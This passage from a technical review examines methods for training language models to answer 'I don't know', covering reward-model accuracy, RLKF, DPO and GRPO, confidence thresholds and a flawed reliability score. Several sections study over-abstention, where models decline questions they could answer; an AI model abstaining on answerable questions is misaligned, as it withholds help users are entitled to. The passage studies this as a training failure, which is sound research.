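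| Training data | Arithmetic: known | Arithmetic: unknown | Arithmetic: mixed | GSM8K: known | GSM8K: unknown | GSM8K: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 73.9% | 49.9% | 55.5% | 95.0% | 27.3% | 73.0% |
| Helpfulness + GSM8K agreement pairs | 60.7% | 41.5% | 50.8% | 42.9% | 56.3% | 52.0% |
| Helpfulness + arithmetic pairs | 90.3% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% | 41.6% | 71.2% |
| Helpfulness + both | 88.4% | 84.7% | 76.4% | 70.6% | 64.9% | 69.1% |

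A reward model trained only on helpfulness data doesn't learn the three-level order. On arithmetic questions that Llama 2 never got right, the reward model was at chance in ranking the abstention above the wrong answer. On GSM8K questions that Llama 2 never got right, it scored the wrong answer higher almost three times out of four. Fein and colleagues found a bias against hedged answers in newer reward models, which is consistent with this.

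Adding the arithmetic pairs raised the score on unknown arithmetic questions from 49.9% to 83.0%, and the score on known ones rose too. A reward model that had only learned to rate abstentions higher would have done worse on the known questions. So the model learned when to rate an abstention above an answer, at least on the kind of question it trained on and with reliable labels.

The results on GSM8K are less encouraging. The full set of training data raised overall accuracy from 51.6% to 67.1%, which leaves a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Part of the gain on unknown questions came from a general shift toward preferring abstentions. With helpfulness data alone, the reward model preferred the answer in 95.0% of known pairs and 72.7% of unknown ones, a gap of 22 points. The arithmetic pairs widened that gap to 33 points, though they contain no word problems. Adding the agreement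 pairs widened it only to 36 and made the reward model favour abstentions more on both kinds of question. When trained on agreement pairs without the arithmetic ones, the reward model preferred the answer about 43% of the time whether or not Llama 2 knew it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the agreement labels.

### What the reliability score rewards

Xu and colleagues judge the trained language model mainly by a "reliability" score of their own. It is a weighted average of accuracy and what they call truthfulness, the share of questions that the model does not answer wrongly. Every abstention counts as truthful, including one on a question the model could have answered. The weight on truthfulness is the model's coverage. With accuracy $a$ and coverage $c$, truthfulness is $a + 1 - c$, and the score simplifies to

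$$\text{reliability} = c\,(a + 1 - c) + (1 - c)\,a = a + c\,(1 - c)$$

The score is accuracy plus a bonus that depends only on how often the model abstains. The bonus is zero for a model that always answers, peaks at 25 points when the model answers half the questions, and falls to zero for one that never answers. It is the same whether the model abstains on the questions it does worst on or on random ones.

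The value of a single abstention therefore changes with coverage. For a model that answers 90% of questions, turning a wrong answer into an abstention gains 0.8 of the credit for a correct answer, while turning a correct answer into an abstention loses 0.2. It could give up nearly four correct answers for each wrong one it removed and still improve its score. At 50% coverage, replacing a wrong answer with an abstention gains nothing. Below 50%, it lowers the score, so the bottom two levels of the order swap and a wrong answer ranks above an abstention.

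An and Xu (2025) show in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* that, on a test made up only of unanswerable questions, a model that always abstains gets a reliability of 0, while a model that makes up answers to half of them gets 0.25. They propose a replacement for this score that combines two others, one for keeping the answers the model had right before training and one for abstaining on the rest. It requires a record of what the model could answer before training, so it only suits comparisons between methods applied to the same model. *Twin Worlds* (2026) still reports the original score unmodified, alongside other measures.

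The problem also appears in Xu and colleagues' own multiplication results. Their trained model abstained on 89.9% of the problems and got only 1.7% wrong. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, never abstained and got 50.2% wrong. The formula gives 17.5 to the trained model and 49.8 to GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues print 47.8 for their model, which matches the formula only if coverage is taken from the whole arithmetic test instead of from multiplication. Even with this higher figure, their model scores slightly below GPT-4o, although they write that GPT-4o is much less reliable than their model on harder tasks.

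Random abstention is a useful baseline. If a model with precision $p$ starts abstaining at random, its precision stays the same while the bonus grows. The best reliability it can reach this way is $\big((1+p)/2\big)^2$, at a coverage of $(1+p)/2$. The results below include this figure.

### Arithmetic, word problems and trivia

For TriviaQA, Xu and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions and tested on 11,313, the same number that Cheng and colleagues tested on. The table gives the share of all questions with each outcome. Coverage and the share of wrong answers follow from the published accuracy and truthfulness.

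| Test and method | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | | | | | |
| No system prompt | 36.1% | 59.4% | 95.5% | 62.2% | 40.4 |
| No system prompt, best random abstention | 26.0% | 42.9% | 68.9% | 62.2% | 47.5 |
| Cautious system prompt | 24.1% | 31.0% | 55.1% | 56.3% | 48.8 |
| PPO, helpfulness reward model | 27.4% | 40.9% | 68.3% | 59.9% | 49.1 |
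| PPO, fixed rewards | 27.6% | 32.4% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 51.6 |
| RLKF | 31.9% | 11.9% | 43.8% | 27.2% | 56.5 |
| Supervised tuning | 52.4% | 37.8% | 90.2% | 41.9% | 61.2 |
| Agreement filter | 37.9% | 20.1% | 58.0% | 34.7% | 62.3 |
| **GSM8K** | | | | | |
| No system prompt | 24.6% | 73.8% | 98.4% | 75.0% | 26.2 |
| No system prompt, best random abstention | 15.6% | 46.9% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 39.1 |
| Cautious system prompt | 10.4% | 35.7% | 46.1% | 77.4% | 35.2 |
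| PPO, helpfulness reward model | 17.4% | 57.1% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 36.4 |
| PPO, fixed rewards | 8.6% | 40.4% | 49.0% | 82.4% | 33.6 |
| RLKF | 17.0% | 40.4% | 57.4% | 70.4% | 41.5 |
| Supervised tuning | 4.7% | 15.5% | 20.2% | 76.8% | 20.8 |
| Agreement filter | 20.1% | 22.9% | 43.0% | 53.3% | 44.6 |
| **TriviaQA** | | | | | |
| No system prompt | 58.9% | 38.8% | 97.7% | 39.8% | 61.1 |
| No system prompt, best random abstention | 48.2% | 31.9% | 80.1% | 39.8% | 64.2 |
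| Cautious system prompt | 42.4% | 36.3% | 78.7% | 46.1% | 59.2 |
| PPO, helpfulness reward model | 51.7% | 36.7% | 88.4% | 41.5% | 62.0 |
| RLKF | 50.1% | 18.1% | 68.2% | 26.5% | 71.8 |

RLKF worked best on arithmetic. Compared with Llama 2 without a system prompt, the RLKF model's share of correct answers was 4.2 percentage points lower and its share of wrong answers was 47.5 points lower. It abstained on about 4% of additions, 57% of subtractions, 73% of divisions and 90% of multiplications, whereas Llama 2's abstentions before training were spread evenly across easy and hard problems. The trained model is better at choosing when to answer, though much of the improvement could come from a crude rule such as "abstain on multiplication".

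On TriviaQA, precision rose from 60.2% to 73.5%, while accuracy fell from 58.9% to 50.1% and coverage from 97.7% to 68.2%. Across the 11,313 test questions, the model gave about 1,000 fewer correct answers and about 2,340 fewer wrong ones. Abstaining at random to reach the same coverage would have removed about 2,010 correct answers and about 1,330 wrong ones. If an abstention does neither good nor harm, the change is worthwhile when a wrong answer does at least 43% as much harm as a correct one does good.

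The clearest evidence that the abstention pairs matter comes from comparing RLKF with the run that used the helpfulness reward model. Both used PPO on the same prompts, and only the reward model differed. On TriviaQA, RLKF's rate of correct answers was 1.6 points lower than that run's, and its rate of wrong answers was 18.6 points lower. Llama 2's default cautious system prompt did far worse, reducing correct answers by 16.5 points and wrong ones by only 2.5.

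On GSM8K, RLKF's precision was 29.6%, compared with 25.0% for the original model. Its reliability of 41.5 is only 2.4 points better than random abstention could achieve, and none of the other trained models reached that level. This fits with the reward model's weak ranking on GSM8K, where it put a third of the pairs in the wrong order and so gave PPO little to learn from.

"PPO, fixed rewards" replaces the reward model with fixed scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. TruthRL later adopted the same scheme, according to *TIAR* (2026). The fixed-reward run's risk on arithmetic was 54.0%, twice that of RLKF. This seems to favour reward models, but the gap may reflect RLKF's extra training data. Fixed rewards need a reference answer, so the fixed-reward run could learn only from the arithmetic prompts, while RLKF's reward model had already trained on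 10,000 other arithmetic questions.

### Where supervised tuning and voting did better

Supervised tuning on the chosen responses beat RLKF on arithmetic by the reliability score, 61.2 to 56.5, mostly because it improved the model's arithmetic. Accuracy rose to 52.4%, compared with 36.1% for Llama 2 when it answered nearly everything. This is probably because the chosen responses to mixed questions are correct solutions that the model reaches only some of the time, and training on them makes the model reach them more often. But the supervised model was wrong on 37.8% of the questions, against 11.9% for RLKF. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, RLKF is better despite its lower reliability score.

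On GSM8K, the supervised model answered only a fifth of the questions and got 76.8% of those wrong. It had learned to abstain more often, but not which questions to abstain on. Xu and colleagues say this shows that supervised tuning failed to generalise, but they trained this model only on arithmetic, while RLKF's training also included GSM8K questions. The agreement rule could also have supplied GSM8K targets for supervised tuning. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of RLKF's advantage comes from the training method and how much from having seen word problems.

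The agreement filter requires no training. It samples five answers to each question, has ChatGPT extract the final answer from each, and abstains if too few of them match. This takes ten model calls per question, compared with one for RLKF. On GSM8K the filter gave more correct answers than RLKF (20.1% against 17.0%) and far fewer wrong ones (22.9% against 40.4%). On arithmetic it gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

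Since Xu and colleagues used agreement to label the GSM8K training pairs, RLKF can be seen as an attempt to build the filter into the model and avoid running it on every question. On word problems, RLKF kept only part of the filter's benefit. Filtering with a cutoff on the model's token probabilities takes just one call, but the cutoff that worked best for arithmetic left the model answering 98.8% of GSM8K questions.

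*KARL* (2026) also objects that preference-based methods need large amounts of carefully curated data. This applies less to Xu and colleagues, who use programs to build the pairs automatically. Their method still requires sampling and grading many responses, and the results on GSM8K depend heavily on how well the grading works.

### Pairs from a model's internal state

In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) use the same name, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, for a method that also uses the model's internal activations. They had GPT-3.5 write questions and answers from random Wikipedia passages, about 7,000 in Chinese and 7,000 in English. Then they trained a probe to predict whether a model knew the answer, using its activations at the last token of the question, before it began to respond. In most settings, the best probes were right more than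 85% of the time.

That figure somewhat overstates how well the probes perform, because the test excluded borderline questions, which are the hardest to judge. A question counted as known only if all five of the model's sampled answers scored high on consistency, and as unknown only if all five scored low.

The probe is one part of a labelling tool called DreamCatcher. The tool scores each response by adding up four measures: the probe's output, how closely the model's answers agree with one another, how many words the response shares with the reference answer, and how similar the two are in meaning. To get abstentions, Liang and colleagues prompt the model to express uncertainty or admit that it doesn't know, so it writes these in its own words instead of using a fixed template. The ranking depends on the question:

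- If the model's answers are all correct, the best answer beats the uncertain response.
- If they are mixed, the best answer beats the uncertain response, which beats the worst answer.
- If they are all wrong, the uncertain response beats the worst answer.

This differs most from Xu and colleagues' rule on the mixed questions. Each one supplies the whole three-level order, so the reward model is trained directly on where an abstention ranks when the language model answers correctly only some of the time. But mixed questions make up only 8 to 10% of the data.

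A more basic weakness of the labels is that DreamCatcher counts a response as correct if its total score is above the median, so about half of all responses are labelled correct however much the model knows. This probably explains why the share of known questions was between 45% and 52% for all five models that Liang and colleagues trained. A model that could answer 90% of the questions would still have about half its responses labelled incorrect, and the pairs would teach it to abstain on questions it knew. In a check of 200 responses, DreamCatcher agreed with a human annotator on 81%, and the annotator rejected 23% of the responses DreamCatcher had labelled correct.

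Liang and colleagues mixed these pairs with an equal amount of general preference data and trained a reward model for each language model. Each reward model started from its language model, so it could draw on the same internal knowledge. The table shows how often each reward model ranked test pairs correctly and how the language model's benchmark scores changed after PPO.

| Model | Reward model: known | Reward model: unknown | Reward model: mixed | Average of eight benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
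|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-chat-14B | 82.7% | 87.1% | 77.8% | 53.0% → 56.2% | 43.7% → 49.1% |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 65.7% | 81.6% | 61.1% | 46.8% → 48.5% | 49.1% → 50.3% |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 60.0% | 38.2% → 38.8% | 21.5% → 20.9% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 78.9% | 89.2% | 57.6% | 33.9% → 34.5% | 27.5% → 28.3% |
| Ziya-reader-13B | 93.5% | 82.4% | 64.5% | 41.7% → 42.2% | 34.8% → 37.9% |

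The reward models did well on known and unknown questions, again much better than a bias toward either response could explain. Liang and colleagues noticed that accuracy on these questions rose quickly during training, and suggest that the reward model uses information the language model already contains about which questions it can answer. That is plausible, but the test is partly circular because the probe's output goes into the labels and the reward model starts with the same activations that the probe reads. On mixed questions, where the full order matters most, accuracy was only 58 to 65% for four of the five models. The reward models had few of these questions to learn from.

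A model that almost never abstains gives PPO almost no abstentions to reward, so on some training prompts Liang and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of the preferred response and let the model continue from there. These tokens didn't count toward the loss, but they led the model to try responses it would seldom have begun by itself. Liang and colleagues also set the penalty for drifting from the original model to zero, so PPO could change the model as much as needed to increase the reward.

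The benchmark gains were mostly small. For Qwen-chat-7B, nearly all of the average gain came from the ARC benchmark, where its score rose from 63.1% to 75.4%. Its scores on the other seven benchmarks rose by 0.2 points on average. Some of Liang and colleagues' training questions were multiple-choice, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format. Four of the five models improved on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

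Liang and colleagues don't report how often the trained models abstained or how many wrong answers that prevented. They also compare each model only with itself before training, so the gains could come from the general preference data or from PPO itself. Their experiments support the claim that a reward model can learn most of the order, at least as DreamCatcher labels it. Xu and colleagues' results on arithmetic and TriviaQA are better evidence that the language model then abstains on the right questions.

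## How sure must the model be before it answers?

The three-level order ranks responses but doesn't specify how much better one is than another. A model that learns it still acquires a break-even confidence, the probability of being right at which answering and abstaining are equally good. The model mostly abstains below that probability and mostly answers above it. If developers don't choose this threshold, the training settings and the way they build the preference pairs determine it.

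Models can have a confidence threshold for answering before any of this training. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers let Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, abstain but didn't tell it how confident it had to be to answer. It tended to answer unless its calibrated confidence was below 38.6%.

### A threshold from a bare order

The derivation below is our own. It rests on four assumptions:

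- The model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and nothing about its answers shows which of them are right.
- It answers each question in the group correctly with probability $p$.
- Each question supplies one pair, made from one sampled answer. A correct answer beats the abstention, and a wrong one loses to it.
- Training fits the pairs perfectly.

Answering then wins in a share $p$ of the group's pairs. A reward model that can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones has to give them all the same reward, and the best Bradley-Terry fit matches the predicted win rate to the actual one:

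$$\sigma(r_{\text{answer}} - r_{\text{abstain}}) = p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_{\text{answer}} - r_{\text{abstain}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reward for answering minus the reward for abstaining is −1.1 when the model is right a quarter of the time, 0 at a half and 1.1 at three quarters, so the break-even is 50%. Best-of-n selection picks the sample with the highest reward, so it switches from abstaining to answering at exactly that point, as long as the samples include both an answer and an abstention. The break-even is 50% because every pair is counted once, which makes losing a correct answer as bad as giving a wrong one.

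The first assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. If the model can tell some of the questions apart, we can divide them into smaller groups, and the formula holds in each group with its own $p$.

DPO brings in the reference model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the odds between two responses under an ideal DPO policy. They are the reference model's odds, multiplied by a factor that depends on how often the first response truly wins. Here that share is $p$, so

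$$\frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi(\text{abstain})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{abstain})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model answers 20 times for every time it abstains. The trained model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the right-hand side equals 1, so $p/(1-p) = 20^{-\beta}$. This gives a $p$ of about 43% at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 5% at $\beta = 1$. The table shows how often the ideal model answers.

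| Chance that its answer is right | Answers at β = 0.1 | Answers at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.1% | 51% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 83% |
| 40% | 26% | 93% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 97% |

At $\beta = 1$, the model still answers 83% of the questions that it gets right only one time in five, even though abstention is the preferred response in four fifths of the pairs on those questions. A low $\beta$ brings the break-even accuracy close to 50% and makes the switch from abstaining to answering sharp.

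The formula's most doubtful assumption is that training fits it perfectly. For questions that the model gets right 90% of the time, the formula at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the reference odds by $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. Training will probably stop long before the odds change that much, leaving the model closer to its reference than the formula predicts. If the reference seldom abstains, the trained model will probably answer more often than it should.

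### Thresholds inside published pair rules

Cheng and colleagues label each question from ten samples rather than one. Under their strictest rule, answering is preferred only if all ten samples are correct, which happens with probability $p^{10}$ if each is correct with probability $p$. The break-even is therefore $p^{10} = 0.5$, or $p$ of about 93%. Likewise, known-question thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give break-evens of about 7%, 45% and 84%.

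Two details of their procedure shift the 93% break-even slightly. The pair for an "unknown" question needs a wrong answer, and a model that is nearly always right may not produce one. If the warmed-up model gave ten fresh answers at the same success rate, the missing pairs would lower the break-even to about 91%. The reference model has little effect at their $\beta$ of 0.1. If it favoured answering by 20 to 1, the break-even would fall only from 93% to 92%.

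Xu and colleagues compare an answer with an abstention only when all the samples are correct or none are. With $N$ samples, the first happens with probability $p^N$ and the second with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the learned gap becomes

$$r_{\text{answer}} - r_{\text{abstain}} = \ln\frac{p^N}{(1-p)^N} = N\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The break-even stays at 50%, but the switch from "I don't know" to answering is $N$ times steeper. On questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, the odds favor answering by 1.5 to 1 with one sample and 58 to 1 with ten.

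That steepness depends on very little data. Out of 10,000 questions with a 60% success rate, about 60 would have all ten samples correct and about one would have none correct. The other 9,939 produce no comparison with an abstention, so a reward model's estimate of the 58-to-1 ratio would depend on that single question.

### From costs to a threshold

Decision theory works in the other direction, deriving a threshold from the penalty for each outcome. Chow worked out the rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. If the penalty is 1 for an error, $c$ for declining and 0 for a correct decision, the system should decide only when its chance of being right exceeds $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule doesn't require an exact probability. At $c = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities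 of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Likewise, to abstain well, a language model only has to determine whether its chance of being right is above the threshold.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the same rule in the form of exam marks. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence that the examiner wants. The expected score for answering is

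$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50% and a penalty of 9 to 90%, since one wrong answer then cancels nine correct ones. For 75%, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

A penalty of $\lambda$ for a wrong answer implies a confidence threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Xu and colleagues tried fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which imply a threshold of 50%. One of the prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a study that included 11 frontier models, sets the penalty at 100 points, for a threshold of 99%.

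Kalai and colleagues later changed the marks. Their 2026 version gives 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, according to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). The threshold is the same, because multiplying the old marks by $1-t$ and adding $t$ gives the new ones.

### Putting the size of the penalty into the pairs

A reward can include a penalty for a wrong answer, but a preference pair records only which response won. A developer who trains on preference pairs and wants a threshold other than 50% therefore has to set it another way.

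The simplest is to count some pairs more than others. Suppose each abstention-over-wrong pair has weight $w$ in the loss and each correct-over-abstention pair has weight 1. Under the earlier assumptions, the best fit becomes

$$r_{\text{answer}} - r_{\text{abstain}} = \ln\frac{p}{w(1-p)}$$

and the break-even moves to $w/(1+w)$. A weight of 3 gives 75% and a weight of 9 gives 90%, the same numbers as for Kalai and colleagues' penalties. In DPO the reference model still pulls on the result. With reference odds of 20 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 3 gives 69%, and reaching 75% takes a weight of about 4.

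Developers can also apply a weight without meaning to. Suppose a model gets 80% of its training questions right, and a developer balances the dataset so that each kind of pair makes up half. The abstention-over-wrong pairs then count four times as heavily relative to the others, and the break-even rises from 50% to 80%. In general, balancing moves the break-even to the model's average accuracy on the training questions. These results come from algebra, and an experiment is still needed to show how closely a trained model follows the weights.

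#### Offsets

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, encode magnitude differently. Their version of DPO, called ODPO, pushes the chosen response's implied reward above the rejected one's by at least $\Delta_r$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \Delta_r\big)$$

The offset $\Delta_r$ grows with the difference in quality between the two responses. In the main experiments, it is the logarithm of the difference between the responses' scores.

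A large offset on abstention-over-wrong pairs looks like a natural way to make wrong answers expensive, but it moves the break-even less than one might expect. Let $\delta_W$ be the offset on those pairs and $\delta_A$ the offset on correct-over-abstention pairs. With even reference odds, the loss is lowest at a gap of zero when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\sigma(\delta_W)}{\sigma(\delta_A)}$$

If $\delta_A$ is zero, the right-hand side can't exceed 2, so the break-even never goes above 67%, however large the other offset is. This is because an offset changes how big a lead the loss requires, but the pull from any single pair is limited.

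Marks of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer imply that the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. ODPO with Amini and colleagues' logarithmic offset gives a break-even of only 60% for the same marks. Dividing all three marks by 4 doesn't change the best decision under the marks, but it raises the ODPO break-even to 68%. Weighting is a more predictable way to reach a chosen threshold.

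Amini and colleagues tested ODPO on making film reviews more positive, reducing toxic text and summarising Reddit posts. ODPO beat DPO most clearly when there were few preference pairs. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity from the starting model's level, while ODPO cut it almost by half. None of these tasks involved abstention.

#### Ties

Sometimes a developer wants to label a pair of responses as a tie. If the model gets the Suez Canal question right in six samples out of ten, for example, it may seem wrong to prefer either response. Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley-Terry with two older statistical models of paired comparison that allow ties. Training then widens the reward gap for pairs with a clear winner and drives it towards zero for tied pairs.

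In DPO, a zero reward gap between answering and saying "I don't know" keeps the reference model's odds, so a model that started at 20 to 1 in favour of answering would still answer about 95% of the tied questions, not half of them. Labelling borderline questions as ties therefore preserves the model's behaviour on them, which is useful only if that behaviour was already sensible.

For mixed questions, Liang and colleagues rank the uncertain response below a correct answer and above a wrong one. If the reward model can't distinguish the two answers without the correctness label, the two comparisons cancel, and the gap between its scores for the uncertain response and for either answer shrinks towards zero.

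Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on translation and summarisation. When they added tied pairs to ordinary DPO and still marked one response as the winner, the output got worse and the model stayed closer to its reference model. The two versions of DPO that treat these pairs as ties avoided the loss in quality. They did not test whether the same holds for "I don't know".

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

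Weights and offsets fix one threshold for every user. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question instead, by telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above $t$ and explaining how answers are marked. They intend this for evaluations, and argue that it makes comparisons between models fairer. If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model that abstains often does better under some penalties and one that rarely abstains does better under others, so neither is best overall. If the test states the penalty, a single model could be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

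Moon found that the wording of the prompt affected abstention much more than the stated confidence threshold did. The study tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered the abstention rate, by 0.8 percentage points with that line and 5.5 points without it.

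One explanation is that the models lack a reliable estimate of how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by showing each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asking whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule exactly). Some models also used their own judgement of the answer, so the test doesn't completely isolate how they compare the supplied probability with the threshold.

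Larger models do adjust to the threshold, but not fully. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues' 2026 version includes a case study of four frontier models, which abstained more as the threshold rose. All four still scored lower at 0.75 and 0.9 than a model that always abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* fitted abstention decisions made under instructed thresholds and found that one extra point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold, rather than the full point the rule implies.

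Models can also be trained on stated thresholds, and Cheng and colleagues tried an early supervised version of this. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should answer more when the threshold is lower. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, did better, answering 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. It scored better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not been trained on, but not at 0.75. These results for the second version come from a single training run.

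#### Why reinforcement learning can lose the threshold

Reinforcement learning can use Kalai and colleagues' marks as rewards, with a different threshold in each prompt. A method called explicit risk thresholding did this, but the resulting model's error rate hardly changed with the stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

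That division can remove the effect of the penalty's size. In a group of four abstentions and four wrong answers, each abstention scores 1 and each wrong answer −1 after the division, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. He and colleagues found that groups with all three (correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions) were rare and became rarer during training. In most groups, then, GRPO keeps only the order of the rewards, much as preference pairs do.

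He and colleagues dropped the division. Large penalties then dominated the updates, so they also multiplied all the rewards at threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$, with $b$ rising from 0 to 1 during training. This shrinks the rewards at high thresholds without changing whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected reward. As the stated threshold increased from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the abstention rates at different thresholds were nearly the same again.

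*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids sampling thresholds, which it describes as unstable. The model states a confidence $c$ with each answer, and a separate rule keeps the answer only if $c$ is at least $t$. The reward averages the penalty over all possible thresholds. The calculation is simplest with marks of $1-t$ for a correct answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, which are Kalai and colleagues' marks multiplied by $1-t$. If every threshold is equally likely, the expected reward is

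$$\int_0^c (p-t)\,dt = pc - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

The model maximizes its expected score by stating a confidence $c$ equal to $p$, its true chance of being right. Users can then choose the threshold when they use the model, but they need a separate filter to withhold answers whose confidence falls below it.

He and colleagues' model needs no such filter, but it is worst at meeting its accuracy target on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, it got under 5% right when it had to answer every question. When it could choose which questions to answer, its accuracy on those it answered was below the target by an average of 38 percentage points across the stated thresholds, compared with 39 for a model trained with a plain right-or-wrong reward.

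## Why can training end in too much abstention?

A model that fit its preference pairs perfectly would switch between abstaining and answering at the break-even confidence, but real training can produce too few abstentions or too many. An and colleagues warn that a model tuned to abstain may keep hallucinating, or may abstain on questions it could have answered. The DPO loss explains fairly directly why a model might abstain too little. Abstaining too much has more to do with repeating one response across thousands of pairs.

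### What a training step does to an abstention pair

Take a pair in which "I don't know" is the chosen response $y_w$ and a particular wrong answer is the rejected response $y_l$. One DPO step moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, g\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad g = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

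where $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction that increases a quantity fastest. The step pushes up the logarithm of the abstention's probability and pushes down that of the wrong answer. The factor $g$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the abstention's implied reward pulls ahead, so a pair loses influence once the model has learned it.

The loss gives equal weight to making the abstention more likely and making the wrong answer less likely, but only the first has a limit. An abstention that starts at a probability of 2% can become at most 50 times more likely, while the wrong answer's probability can shrink by any factor. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss therefore approaches its minimum whenever the probability of the rejected response (here, the wrong answer) approaches zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen response (the abstention).

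In the first section's example, training raised the probability of "I don't know" from 2% to 10%, lowered that of the wrong answer from 30% to 15%, and reduced the loss to 0.58. If the two probabilities had instead fallen to 1% and 1.5%, the loss would be the same, because it depends only on their ratio. The model would then abstain half as often as it did before training, and 97.5% of the probability would belong to responses outside the pair.

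Cho and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on general preference data. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, but the probability of the rejected ones fell faster. They trained on 1% of the dataset for 100 passes, which exaggerates the effect.

Lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of other responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" when DPO trains a model on responses it didn't write itself. Pushing down an already unlikely response concentrates probability on whichever response is currently most likely. The paper doesn't concern abstention, but the same effect could increase it. If earlier tuning has already made "I don't know" the most likely response, the squeezing effect would make it more likely still. If the most likely response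 is another wrong date, the model would swap one error for another.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show how far the probability can stray. They trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses, and preferring "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". When they used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the problem to pairs whose two responses look alike to the model, and measure this with a score

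$$\langle h_w, h_l\rangle - \lVert h_w\rVert^2$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. A high score means that the chosen response is likely to lose probability. "I don't know" and "1859" have little in common, so ordinary abstention pairs may be fairly safe. A pair that prefers "I'm not sure" to "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1859" looks riskier.

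Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the rejected response dominates. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effect of raising the chosen response's probability from that of lowering the rejected one's, and finds that raising the chosen response accounts for most of the model's movement toward its training targets. Lowering the rejected response mainly affects behaviour outside the training distribution, later in training. If that holds for abstention pairs, the rejected wrong answers matter most on questions unlike those in the training set.

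Cho and colleagues' fix, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

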